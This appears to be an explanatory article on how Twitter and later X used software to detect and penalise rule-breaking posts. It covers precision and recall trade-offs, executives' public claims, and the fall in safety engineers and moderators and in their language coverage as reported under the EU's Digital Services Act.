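# Automated enforcement on X after the cuts to human moderation

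## What is automated enforcement, and how did Twitter use it before 2022?

Automated enforcement is the use of software to penalise a post or account without a person reviewing the case first. It is part of content moderation, the work of finding material that breaks a platform's rules or the law and deciding what to do about it. Large platforms automate much of this work because users post more than any workforce could read. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told the US Senate in written answers after a November 2020 hearing that users sent hundreds of millions of tweets every day and that moderation on that scale needed more machine learning.

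Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. After the purchase, the company cut its safety staff, and its leaders said that software would do more of the enforcement. The size of that change depends on what the software can do and how much Twitter already relied on it.

### How a post moves through moderation

Suppose a user posts a threat against a local politician, with a photograph attached. As the post goes up, software compares the photograph with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Other programs score the text and check the account's behaviour. Twitter's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021), a submission to the UK Parliament, lists behavioural signals including an unconfirmed email address, one person opening several accounts at once, and an account repeatedly mentioning people who do not follow it. If these checks flag nothing, the post stays up.

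It may still come to the platform's attention through a user report, a complaint that a post or account breaks the rules. Reports are a noisy source. Users reported about 11 million accounts in the second half of 2018, and Twitter punished just under 6% of those reported for abuse, hateful content or violent threats (Abril, 2019). Some of the other 94% had presumably done nothing wrong, and Twitter may have missed real violations by others, but the figure doesn't show how many accounts fall into each group.

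Flagged and reported posts then wait in a queue for a content moderator, usually a contractor, who decides whether they break a rule. In March 2020 Twitter began sorting cases by severity so that moderators reached the most dangerous ones first. It announced the change in *Twitter expands its safety rules in relation to COVID-19*, a press release on Zawya. A moderator reviewing the threat against the politician may consider more than its wording. Twitter told the UK Parliament that its reviewers might consider whether the post targets a particular person or group, whether the target or a bystander reported it, the user's record, the severity of the violation and any legitimate public interest in the post.

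If the moderator finds a violation, the platform can limit the post's reach, make the user delete it, lock the account temporarily or suspend it permanently. The platform then notifies the user, who can appeal. At Twitter in 2020, as Dorsey described it, a suspended user logged in and filed an appeal explaining why the account had broken no rule, and an employee typically replied by email. Dorsey called mistakes "inevitable", whether a human or an algorithm made them. Twitter (2019) had reported that it responded to appeals 60% faster after moving the process into its app.

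### Detection is one step, enforcement another

Software can be used at two points in this process. In automated detection, it flags the post, and a person may still make the decision. In automated enforcement, it also applies the penalty. The difference matters most when the software is wrong. A program that mistakes a joke for a threat wastes a minute of a moderator's time if it passes the post on for review, but if it locks the account, the user loses access and has to appeal.

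Much of the dispute about X comes from confusing these two steps, and people were confusing them before Musk bought the company. In April 2019 Twitter announced that 38% of the abusive content it acted on "is surfaced proactively for human review". Michele Austin of Twitter Canada likewise told a parliamentary committee that technology flagged the cases "for us to review", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But the Washington Examiner headlined its article *A #meantweet or something worse? Twitter often lets AI be the judge*, although the article quoted Dorsey as telling investors only that the company's models had "proactively detected" the 38%.

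Twitter did not always make clear whether software or a moderator had removed a tweet. In its letter to shareholders for the third quarter of 2019, Twitter wrote that more than half of the tweets it removed for abuse were "taken down without a bystander or first-person report". This means that users had not reported those tweets, but moderators could still have decided to remove them. Newcomb (2019), in *Twitter Says A.I. Is Now Removing Over Half of Its Abusive Tweets*, took it to mean that automated tools had removed them. In its transparency report for the first half of that year, Twitter (2019) again described technology that surfaced tweets and an increased focus on finding content "for human review".

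The company let software act alone in some cases. In his answers to the Senate, Dorsey referred to algorithms that "surface and take action against" violations. None of the percentages above shows the share of cases in which software acted alone.

### How the software decides, and how it goes wrong

Hash matching is the simplest method. A program turns an uploaded file into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of files that investigators have already identified as illegal. PhotoDNA, a widely used tool, finds known images of child sexual abuse this way. Technology companies also share a database of terrorist propaganda, which held more than 100,000 hashes by the time of Dorsey's answers. A match is strong evidence, but hash matching will miss a new image because its hash isn't on the list.

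A heuristic is a rule that a person writes, such as "flag any new account that posts the same link fifty times in an hour". X describes heuristics on its transparency site as common patterns of behaviour, text or keywords, and uses them to react quickly to new kinds of violation. Staff can write one in an afternoon, but spammers can often work around it about as quickly.

A classifier is a model that engineers train on thousands of posts moderators have already labelled as violations or as harmless. It learns which features go with which label. X, for example, trains its abuse model on past abuse violations. The classifier gives each new post a score, which estimates how likely the post is to break the rule. The platform sets a decision threshold, and the software flags posts that score above it.

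Precision and recall measure how well this works. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, and a classifier catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts. It correctly flags 8,000 posts and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 8,000 out of 17,900, or about 45%.

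Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Violations missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 500 | 16% |
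| Middle | 80% | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 2,000 | 45% |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 990 | 5,000 | 83% |

With the high threshold, 90% fewer innocent users are flagged, but the number of violations that stay up rises from 2,000 to 5,000. Only a better classifier, or a person checking its output, can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

Precision falls when violations are rarer. If only 1,000 of the million posts broke the rule, the same classifier at the middle threshold would flag 800 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, a precision of about 7%. So a tool that works tolerably on a common offence can be close to useless on a rare one without human review.

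This is why a platform may want more than one threshold. A low threshold suits a queue that moderators will read, because they can discard the wrong flags, but automatic penalties need a high one. X takes a similar approach, sending flagged posts to reviewers or, in some cases, acting on them automatically, depending on how accurate the model has been. To confirm an automation's precision before launching it, X has people check a test sample item by item.

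Recall is much harder to check than precision, because someone has to look for violations among the posts that the software did not flag. In the worked example, 2,000 of those 982,100 posts are violations, so a reviewer would have to read about 490 posts on average to find one. A platform can therefore know its precision quite well but have only a vague idea of its recall.

### Twitter's automation up to October 2022

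Twitter said that in the spring of 2018 its teams reviewed potentially abusive tweets only after somebody reported them, so the share that technology found first was 0%. A year later, technology found 38% of the abusive content Twitter acted on, and Twitter's report for the first half of 2019 put the share at more than 50%. That report gives the share a year earlier as 20%, while the April post gives 0%. The two may refer to different months, but Twitter did not explain the difference. Tech Brew (2020) reported that Dorsey wanted to reach 90%. In July 2021 Twitter gave the share as 65%, again describing the content as "surfaced proactively for human review".

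The shares were higher for the most serious material. Technology first identified 91% of the accounts that Twitter suspended for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2019, and 90% in the second half of 2020. For terrorism, the figures were 87% and 96% in the same periods. Hash matching probably accounts for some of the difference, since it can detect copies of known abuse images, while whether a remark is an insult can depend on the relationship between the people involved.

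Newcomb pointed out that the abuse figure counts only tweets that Twitter removed. These percentages do not measure recall, which is the share of all violating tweets that the software caught. Suppose users post 1,000 abusive tweets and Twitter removes 100, of which software found 65. Twitter could truthfully report 65%, though the software caught only 6.5% of the abusive tweets. The percentage would also rise if Twitter stopped acting on user reports, even if the software did not improve.

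Twitter also did not publish the data outsiders would need to calculate precision. In a filing under a European law on child abuse detection, Twitter (2022) reported 532,898 suspensions for child sexual exploitation but said it did not track accounts that it reviewed and left alone, which would include those the software had wrongly flagged.

Twitter made its clearest promise about the limits of automation at the start of the pandemic. On 16 March, Twitter (2020) announced that it was increasing its use of machine learning and automation to take "a wide range of ..." on potentially abusive and manipulative content. It warned that automated systems sometimes lack the context that its teams bring and would make mistakes. It therefore promised that "we will not permanently suspend any accounts based solely on our automated enforcement systems."

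The promise covered only permanent suspension, so software could still remove a tweet or lock an account. Twitter made it as one of several pandemic measures and gave no end date, so it is weak evidence of the company's policy in 2022.

It is hard to tell whether Twitter kept that promise. Twitter (2022) wrote that in the first half of 2021 it had permanently suspended 453,754 accounts for child sexual exploitation, and that internal tools and hash matching had "proactively identified and removed" 89% of them. Taken literally, that is the kind of automated enforcement Twitter had promised not to use. In its next report, which Search Engine Journal quoted, Twitter described the same tools as surfacing content "for further review and, if appropriate, removal", which fits the promise. Neither description includes the number of suspensions that a person checked.

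Spam is a clearer case. Nick Pickles (2020), a Twitter policy director, told a US House committee that the company had challenged more than 97 million accounts in the first half of 2019 for signs of platform manipulation, the use of fake or automated accounts to try to distort the conversation. A challenge requires the user to show that a person controls the account by solving a puzzle that is difficult for bots or resetting a password. Fortune (2019) reported that Twitter had nearly 1,500 reviewers in August 2019. To vet the roughly 536,000 accounts challenged each day, each reviewer would have had to check more than 350 a day, including weekends, on top of all other work. Software must therefore have issued nearly all of these challenges alone.

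Twitter could tolerate many wrong flags here because the penalty was light. A real person could usually clear a challenge in a minute or so, without a moderator. A harsher anti-spam feature, known inside the company as ROPO, put an account into read-only mode until the user verified a phone number. It became public in 2022 through disclosures by Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, who alleged that an executive had tried to switch it off, as Risky Biz News reported.

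Twitter's enforcement was already heavily automated when Musk bought the company. Twitter said that software found most of the abuse it acted on, that people reviewed what the software found, and that machines handled suspected spam accounts largely on their own. For January to June 2022, the last full half-year before the sale, Twitter published no full report. It gave only counts of its actions, overall and for each rule, and did not say what share was due to technology. In that period, Twitter required users to remove 6,586,109 pieces of content and suspended 1,618,855 accounts, 691,704 of them for child sexual exploitation.

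### Two laws that require disclosure

Twitter published most of these figures voluntarily, but two laws have since made some disclosure compulsory. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, let them contest the decision, and file the statement in a public database. The largest platforms must also report regularly on removals, appeals and their use of automation. Australia's Online Safety Act lets the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, send a platform a transparency notice, which is a legally binding set of questions about how it protects users. Platforms that fail to answer can face financial penalties.

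For every decision in the European database, platforms report separately whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed the 353 million statements that eight social networks filed in the database's first 100 days. LinkedIn marked 64% of its decisions as detected by software and decided by people, while TikTok marked 92% as automated in both detection and decision. However, platforms fill in these fields themselves, and not always consistently. Facebook stated in its transparency report that about 94% of its content removals were automated, yet it marked none of its decisions in the database as fully automated.

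## What did X's leaders say automation would do?

X's leaders made most of their claims about automation in interviews, tweets, blog posts and evidence to the US Senate, rather than in these filings. They said software would find more violations and act on them faster. They did not say it would replace content moderators altogether, and at one point they announced plans to hire more.

### Ella Irwin's account in December 2022

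On 1 December 2022, Ella Irwin, who had become Twitter's head of trust and safety after Musk bought the company, gave Reuters the first interview by a Twitter executive since the sale. Paul and Dang (2022), in *Exclusive-Twitter exec says moving fast on moderation, as harmful content surges*, reported that Twitter was relying heavily on automation, preferred to limit the reach of some tweets rather than remove them, and had dropped certain manual reviews. They did not report which ones. Irwin said Musk thought the company had relied too much on slow, labour-intensive human review and had encouraged her team to "take more risks, move fast, get the platform safe".

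Irwin's clearest example came from child safety. Twitter had begun to automatically take down tweets reported by trusted people with a record of flagging harmful posts accurately. The removal is automated, but a person still detects the harmful post, and the software can rely on the reporter's record without assessing the tweet. Carolina Christofoletti, who researches child sexual abuse material at the company TRM Labs, told Reuters that Twitter had recently taken down some content as little as 30 seconds after she reported it. That supports Irwin's claim about speed, although Christofoletti is a specialist and Twitter may have handled ordinary users' reports differently.

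Twitter was also restricting hashtags and search results that people often used to find abuse, such as results for "teen" pornography. Irwin said it did this regardless of the effect on "benign uses" of the same terms. This meant accepting lower precision in return for higher recall.

She added that Twitter, working with a cybersecurity group called Ghost Data, had taken down about 44,000 accounts involved in child safety violations. In the first half of 2022, before Musk arrived, Twitter suspended about that many accounts for child sexual exploitation every twelve days. The 44,000 figure is also weak evidence of what Twitter's own software could find, because an outside group helped.

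Former employees told Paul and Dang that Twitter had been planning part of this approach since 2021, and that Musk's management had sped it up. Before the sale, Twitter already limited the reach of some tweets and had written the practice into its hateful conduct policy. Irwin said the company had also discussed acting automatically on trusted reports, but there had been "some hesitancy and frankly just some delay".

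Irwin said that layoffs had not significantly affected the company's "Health" divisions, which handled safety, and that the number of people working on child safety had not changed. But two people familiar with the cuts said that the company had laid off more than half of the Health engineering unit. A company might need fewer reviewers if its automation improves, but laying off the engineers who build and maintain it makes it harder to improve.

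The day after Irwin's interview, Musk promised the French president, Emmanuel Macron, a "significant reinforcement of content moderation". That could have meant more moderators, better software or both.

Twitter made further cuts to its trust and safety staff on 6 January 2023. In Reuters' *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation* (2023), Irwin confirmed the cuts but said the company had "thousands of people" working on content moderation and had not cut "the teams that do that work daily". Her statement covers the people who review posts, but not those who write the rules or correct mistakes. Bloomberg had reported that the cuts eliminated workers on the teams for misinformation policy, state media and global appeals. Irwin said some of the affected areas no longer had enough work.

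### Limiting reach in place of suspension

In April 2023 Twitter announced that it would put public labels on some tweets whose reach it had limited for potentially breaking its hateful conduct policy. Each label names the policy, and Twitter makes the labeled tweet harder to find and places no advertisements next to it. Twitter did not say in the announcement whether software or moderators would choose the tweets. But automation is easier to defend when the penalty is lighter than suspension, because an author whose tweet is wrongly labeled loses some readers but keeps the account.

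Twitter Safety set out the policy in tweets on 17 April, and NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site, quoted them. Twitter would restrict the reach of most violations and reserve suspensions for severe ones. It would "strive to maintain a very low error rate" for suspensions, but it gave no figure. Twitter offered less protection against wrong labels. Users whose tweets were labeled could send feedback, but Twitter did not guarantee a reply and was still working on a way to appeal.

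By July Twitter had labelled more than 700,000 tweets, according to Gadgetblog's *Twitter says it limited the reach of over 700,000 tweets*. The company said that a label reduced a tweet's reach by 81%, that more than a third of users deleted their tweet after learning it had been labelled, and that only 4% appealed.

The 81% figure may not measure the effect of the label. The marketing agency esome described it as how much less reach a labelled post got than a "healthy" one, but hateful tweets might have spread more or less widely than ordinary tweets even without a label. The low appeal rate also does not mean that 96% of the labels were correct, because authors could not appeal when the labels were announced, and those who had deleted their tweets had little reason to.

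PhoneArena's *Twitter limited the reach of 700,000 tweets since April* also quoted a 12 July tweet in which Twitter Safety said that more than 99.99% of tweet views were of content that followed its rules. That allows up to 100,000 views of violating tweets in every billion. If Twitter counted only the violations it had identified, every violation it missed would have raised the percentage. Gadgetblog pointed out that most researchers could not check the figure because Twitter had started charging for access to its data.

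### What Linda Yaccarino told the Senate

Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from June 2023, made more detailed claims at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on online child sexual exploitation on 31 January 2024. In *Written Testimony of Linda Yaccarino* (2024), she said that X had suspended 12.4 million accounts for child sexual exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million in 2022. She credited X's investment in "additional tools and technology".

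She also said that when an uploaded file matched the hash of known abuse material, X's software could suspend the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, "in minutes without human involvement". The company sent its first automated report in February 2023. Until then, an employee had reviewed and written every report.

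This is an explicit claim of automated enforcement, but the automation covers only known files and accounts for a small part of X's reporting. X sent about 850,000 reports to NCMEC in 2023, and just over 50,000 in the year before the hearing were fully automated. From June to November alone, moderators sent an average of 64,000 a month by hand, or about 384,000 in total, up from an earlier average of 6,300 a month. Yaccarino attributed the increase to better training. In her later answers to the committee, *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024), she added that about 200 agents were now trained and authorised to send reports, up from about 20 before the sale.

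By her own figures, people contributed far more to the increase than full automation did. But the figures do not quite add up. Even if moderators had sent 64,000 reports every month from April to December, manual and automated reports together would total about 650,000, leaving some 200,000 unexplained.

The rise in suspensions is also hard to interpret. Yaccarino wrote that X had not generally seen a marked increase in the prevalence of abuse material, which implies that X was catching more of it. But she also wrote that X had become more aggressive in automated enforcement against accounts that "engage with" the material. If X suspends people for engaging with a post as well as for publishing it, suspensions will rise even if its software detects no more posts. And the rise appears to have begun before X introduced most of the tools Yaccarino described. If the counts are comparable, fewer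 than 700,000 of the 2.3 million suspensions in 2022 came in the first half of the year and about 1.6 million in the second.

Yaccarino updated the committee on the search restrictions that Irwin had announced. She said X had added more than 2,500 terms to its list of blocked searches, and that successful searches for known patterns of abuse material had fallen by over 99% since December 2022. Because blocked searches cannot succeed, the drop shows how thoroughly X blocked them, but not how much of the material remained on the platform.

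#### "Not managed by artificial intelligence"

After the hearing, Senator Peter Welch asked in writing how much of X's content moderation was managed by artificial intelligence. Yaccarino gave no percentage and replied that moderation "is not managed by artificial intelligence" but by members of the trust and safety team.

This seems to conflict with her description of suspensions "without human involvement", a phrase she repeated to Senator Ted Cruz in the same set of answers. The two statements are compatible if she meant that people choose the rules and tools while software applies some of the penalties alone. Her other answers fit that reading. Some of X's text-detection tools suspended accounts automatically, while others flagged them for human review. When a classifier gave an image or video a high risk score, X sent it to a person.

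Cruz also asked what a human reviewer could provide that an automated tool could not. Yaccarino called people "essential" for understanding context, investigating how accounts behave and analysing networks of offenders. She also said X had billions of accounts and could not enforce its policies at that scale without automated tools.

Yaccarino told Welch that X intended to follow a "technology-first strategy" in content moderation. Her example was Community Notes, which lets users write and rate notes that add context to misleading posts. An algorithm publishes a note if users who have tended to disagree in the past find it helpful. She said the feature reduced X's reliance on centralised and manual moderation. But Community Notes is not automated enforcement, because a note does not penalise the post's author. It shifts at least as much work from paid moderators to unpaid volunteers as to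 machines.

Yaccarino also acknowledged mistakes by a model that the company launched in February 2023 to detect text about child sexual exploitation. After "several false positives", the company restricted the model to some languages and some users. It had led to 65,000 suspensions by the time of her answers, but she did not say how many mistakes it had made.

When Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022, he also said he aimed to defeat spam bots and authenticate all humans. Asked how X checked that a user was human, Yaccarino wrote that it analysed signals from the account and also used paid subscriptions, because subscribers supplied payment details and identification.

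#### Fewer people, and a plan to hire

Senator Chuck Grassley asked how layoffs had affected X's ability to protect children. Yaccarino answered that the company's capacity to combat child sexual abuse material "has not been impacted, rather enhanced". About 2,300 people worked on trust and safety by then, down from 3,317 in May 2022. Her answer was the closest she came to saying that a smaller workforce was enough, but one of her reasons was the tenfold increase in trained agents, so she was not crediting technology alone.

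Four days before the hearing, Wagner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's X vows 100-person content moderation office in Texas* that the company also aimed to hire 100 full-time content moderators for a new centre in Austin. Wagner's source was Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations. Yaccarino told the senators that bringing more moderation work in-house would reduce turnover, let moderators specialise and improve quality control.

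The plan suggests that X did not simply want to replace people with software, but it did not necessarily mean a larger workforce. A hundred people would have been about 4% of the 2,300, and Yaccarino said that X would rely less on contractors. She described the new staff as agents and policy specialists, not engineers. Fortune (2024) cited some estimates that Musk had cut 80% of the engineers dedicated to trust and safety.

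### Grok, and later claims about speed

In October 2025 Musk announced that Grok, the language model from his company xAI, would take over X's recommendation algorithm. IBTimes UK's *Is Elon Musk About to Let AI Run X?* called the plan a "Rumoured End of Human Moderation". The article described a system that would drop human-set rules and rely on Grok to interpret posts and choose what users see.

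Recommending posts is a different job from deciding which ones break the rules, so X could have Grok recommend every post and still keep all its moderators. The jobs overlap in one way, since a ranking model can reduce a post's reach without anyone deciding that the post broke a rule.

At about the same time, X's safety account described an older technology, hash matching. In September 2025 it reported that X used hash matching to detect most child sexual abuse material "automatically", according to aggregoctt's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. The article reported more than 4.5 million suspensions under this system in a year, far below the 12.4 million that Yaccarino had given for 2023. The drop could reflect fewer offenders, weaker detection or a change in what X counted.

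Kylie McRoberts, X's head of safety, used a different measure the following month. She said that 309 of X's reports to NCMEC had led to arrests in 2024, with convictions in 10 cases. Arrests are some evidence that the reports were useful, but they also depend on the police and don't show how much material X missed.

The most recent claim is about speed. In October 2026 the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, disclosed that X had met agreed targets for reviewing reports of suspect content more quickly. The evidence came from X's own first quarterly performance report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist content. X could have met the targets with better software, more reviewers or less time spent on each report, so the result is evidence that reviews got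 faster, but not that automation was the reason.

### Four claims that evidence can test

X's leaders rarely stated their claims in a way that outsiders could check. They mostly made four claims about automation, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Closest statement from the company | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds more violations | Yaccarino on the rise in suspensions and reports | The share of independently identified violations that X catches |
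| Software acts faster | Irwin on automatic removal after trusted reports | Time from post or report to action, with automated and manual cases counted separately |
| Software rarely makes mistakes | Twitter Safety on a "very low error rate" for suspensions | Human checks of a random sample of automated penalties, and the overturn rate on appeal |
| Fewer reviewers are enough | Yaccarino on capacity "enhanced" after layoffs | Detection, speed and error rates before and after the cuts, by language and type of violation |

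The claims must be tested together, because X could find more violations just by lowering its decision thresholds. A rise in suspensions supports X's case only if the error rate has not also risen.

The claim about reviewers is the hardest to establish. Yaccarino defended it with evidence about child sexual exploitation, where hash matching can help. But judging threats and hateful posts often requires understanding context, and she said people were needed for that.

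## How many moderators and engineers were left, and what languages did they cover?

The most detailed count of who left after the sale comes from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. In June 2023 the Commissioner sent X a transparency notice about online hate, which asked how many people had worked on safety on 27 October 2022, the day before Musk took over, and how many remained on 31 May 2023. The Commissioner's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) reports X's answers.

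| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers focused on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The deepest cuts were to the engineers who build and maintain the automation. Before the sale, Twitter had about one safety engineer for every ten moderators, and seven months later it had one for every 43. A company replacing reviewers with software would normally raise the ratio of engineers to moderators, at least at first.

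Safety software needs constant upkeep because spammers and abusers change their methods. X could argue that running a finished system takes fewer engineers than building one, and that engineers elsewhere in the company could help, since the count covers only those who focused on safety. X's later reports to the EU include the number of moderators but not engineers, so they don't show whether the company rebuilt the team.

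In December 2022, Ella Irwin claimed that layoffs had barely affected the safety divisions, but two insiders contradicted her. X's own numbers, including the 80% figure, are much closer to the insiders' account, though some engineers may have left after Irwin spoke.

Subtracting the engineers and moderators from the safety totals leaves 1,063 other staff before the sale and 438 afterwards, a fall of 59%. This assumes that the total of 4,062 includes both groups. These other staff presumably included the people who wrote the rules and investigated networks of accounts. The cuts that Irwin confirmed in January 2023 seem to have affected this group.

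Both before and after the sale, Twitter had no staff who worked only on hateful conduct, the subject of the regulator's notice. The table therefore can't show how many people worked on it.

### Why the contractor figures look too small

The number of contract moderators fell by only 308, or 12%. This is hard to reconcile with press reports from November 2022 of mass cuts among Twitter's contractors. Fortune (2023) later wrote that Musk had saved money by "getting rid of many of the outsourced content moderators" who used to police the site.

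Part of the mismatch probably arises because the figures count different groups. Contractors at a technology company do many jobs besides moderation, so Twitter could have dismissed a large share of its contractors and kept most of those who reviewed posts. Timing may also contribute, because X gave the regulator figures for two dates seven months apart. If Twitter had dropped moderators in November and hired replacements by May, the table would show only the net change.

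The figures X gave elsewhere don't resolve the question. Yaccarino gave the Senate a figure of 3,317 trust and safety staff for May 2022, which is 745 fewer than X reported to Australia for that October. Twitter may have expanded the workforce by more than a fifth in the five months before the sale, but it seems more likely that the two counts cover different people.

### From 2,294 moderators to 1,059

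From November 2023, the numbers come from X's DSA reports, which must include the number of content moderators and the languages they work in. The first report listed 2,294 moderators. X had told Australia that it had 2,356 in May, counting both employees and contractors, so there is only a small gap between the two series.

| X's report | Period covered | Moderators | Change from previous report |
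|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First report | 2,294 | |
| April 2024, as revised | 21 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 1,726 | −25% |
| October 2024 | April to September 2024 | 1,275 | −26% |
| April 2025 | October 2024 to March 2025 | 1,486 | +17% |
| October 2025 | April to June 2025 | 1,352 | −9% |
| February 2026 | July to December 2025 | 1,059 | −22% |

The first three figures are X's own. Social Media Today, a trade publication, reported the figures of 1,352 and 1,059. For April 2025, it reported only that X had added 211 moderators, which implies 1,486. X published another report in the summer of 2026, but Social Media Today's article on it gives user numbers and no moderator count.

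The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, calculated from X's original figure for April 2024 that the moderation team had shrunk by almost 20%. On 31 May 2024, X changed the total to 1,726, which makes the fall 25%. A footnote in X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) records the correction but does not explain it.

According to the Australian and European figures combined, Twitter had 2,720 moderators on the day before the sale, and X had 1,059 at the end of 2025, a drop of 61%. About three quarters of that drop came after November 2023, more than a year into Musk's ownership and later than the usual account suggests. The engineers left before most of the moderators did.

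The number of moderators fell by 39% between X's report for the period to March 2024 and its report for the second half of 2025. A shrinking audience does not explain this, because the number of monthly users in the EU fell by 2%, from 66.1 million to 64.8 million. The moderators work for the whole world, so EU users are an imperfect measure of the audience they cover, but the gap between the two declines is wide.

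The team also had more turnover than its totals show. In October 2024 X listed 422 moderators who had been in their current role for less than a year, although the team had shrunk by more than a thousand people over that time. Roughly 1,400 of the 2,294 moderators in the first report must therefore have left or changed roles within about a year. (The figures are approximate because the table of experience adds up to 1,329 people, while X gave the team's size as 1,275.) Another 719 people had held their role for two years or more, so over half of the team had started before or around the time Musk arrived.

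The rise in April 2025 is the only exception to the decline. Some of the 211 may have been among the 100 in-house moderators X had planned to hire in Texas. By the end of 2025, the increase was gone, and X had 216 fewer moderators than in October 2024.

### Which languages the moderators read

Moderators need to know the language of the posts they review because much abuse depends on slang, irony and local politics. X also relies on people to label posts for training its software and to check new automations. A team without a Dutch speaker would find it hard to do either for posts in Dutch.

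According to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023), the first report listed a single moderator with professional proficiency in Dutch. All 2,294 moderators were proficient in English, 81 in German, 52 in French and 41 in Portuguese. The report came out a month after the Hamas attack on Israel, to which Yaccarino had said teams were responding around the clock. According to the Daily Dot, X had 12 moderators who spoke Arabic and two who spoke Hebrew. By the following April, it listed 27 for Arabic and still two for Hebrew.

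X later changed how it counted moderators by language. In the first report, a moderator who knew both English and German appeared under both languages. In the revised report of April 2024, the counts for each language add up to the total number of moderators, so X must have listed each person once. The October 2024 report makes this explicit by giving every moderator one primary language and listing secondary languages in a separate table.

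| EU language | April 2024, revised | October 2024, primary | October 2024, secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,535 | 1,117 | not listed |
| German | 59 | 69 | 71 |
| French | 52 | 67 | 74 |
| Spanish | 29 | 15 | 41 |
| Portuguese | 16 | 5 | 22 |
| Italian | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bulgarian | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Latvian | 1 | not listed | 1 |
| Polish | 1 | not listed | 1 |
| Croatian, Greek, Irish | not listed | not listed | 1 each |
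| Dutch | 0 | not listed | not listed |

English was the primary language of 1,117 of the 1,275 moderators, or 88%. X listed no primary speaker for 17 of the EU's 24 official languages. Even counting secondary speakers, it had no one for 12 of them: Czech, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Romanian, Slovak, Slovenian and Swedish.

It would be wrong to add the two October columns together, because X noted that the secondary numbers "are not separate or distinct" from the primary ones. This could mean only that the same 1,275 people appear in both tables, some of them under a second language. But for every language in both tables, the secondary number is at least as high as the primary one, as it would be if the secondary table also included the primary speakers. X may therefore have had as few as 71 German speakers or as many as 140.

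The change in method also means that X did not necessarily lose 22 German-speaking moderators when the German figure went from 81 to 59. Some of the 81 may have been counted in the English row instead. Portuguese shows a clearer decline because both of its counts used the same method. Its primary speakers fell from 16 to five between April and October 2024. Over the same period, Spanish fell from 29 to 15, while French and German both gained.

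X says it hired for the languages that were most common in the reports its moderators handled. It also says that moderators can pass difficult cases to policy and legal specialists, some of whom know the language concerned. The tables cover the languages most commonly spoken on X in the EU, so X could have moderators who speak rarer languages that it did not list.

That defence is more convincing for Maltese than for Dutch or Polish. In the period to March 2024, X had about 4.3 million logged-in monthly users in the Netherlands and 7.1 million in Poland. It received 7,860 reports of illegal content from the Netherlands and 9,312 from Poland, but the revised table lists no Dutch speaker and only one Polish speaker. The Polish reports come to about 57 a day. One person could perhaps read that many, but not every day of the year, and there were also complaints under X's own rules. Other moderators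 must have handled some of these posts without knowing the language well, unless the specialists took them or the posts were in English.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the volume of posts in each language. It found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic on X had on average 7.5% as many moderators as English for the same amount of content, compared with 55% on YouTube. Italian on X had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts, according to a report on the study in The Media Leader, a trade publication.

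The 7.5% may overstate the disadvantage. Moderators listed under English can also handle images, spam and fake accounts in any language, and some know Spanish or Portuguese as a second language. Using the secondary figure of 41 for Spanish in October 2024 instead of the primary 15 nearly triples coverage, though Spanish would still be far behind English.

INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, compared recent reports from X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube and found that all four platforms had limited moderation capacity for less widely spoken languages. Unlike the others, X also has very little capacity for some widely spoken languages.

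The EU introduced a common format for these reports in July 2025, and the European Commission says the first reports in that format appeared in February 2026. The reports still have problems. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that X had listed slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. They treated this as a minor error in an otherwise fairly complete report. X also gave accuracy figures for its automated systems in only seven of the 24 languages.

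### Does X have fewer moderators than other platforms?

In absolute numbers, X clearly has fewer moderators than TikTok or YouTube. Fortune compared X's 2,294 moderators in 2023 with 6,125 at TikTok and 16,974 at YouTube. X states in its reports that its teams work on cases from across the world and are not assigned only to EU matters, so Fortune was wrong to describe all of X's moderators as working in the EU, and the mistake made X look better staffed than it was. Consistent with those reports, Social Media Today treated the October 2024 figure of 1,275 as X's global headcount.

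TikTok counts differently, giving a figure of 6,287 people "dedicated to the moderation of content in the European Union" in one report quoted by Social Media Today. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described about 15,000 content reviewers worldwide, with dedicated teams for content that needs a particular EU language. Even for the EU, it is unclear whom to count. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) noted that Meta and TikTok also used moderators outside the EU for languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, while some of their moderators in the EU worked in languages such as Turkish and Arabic.

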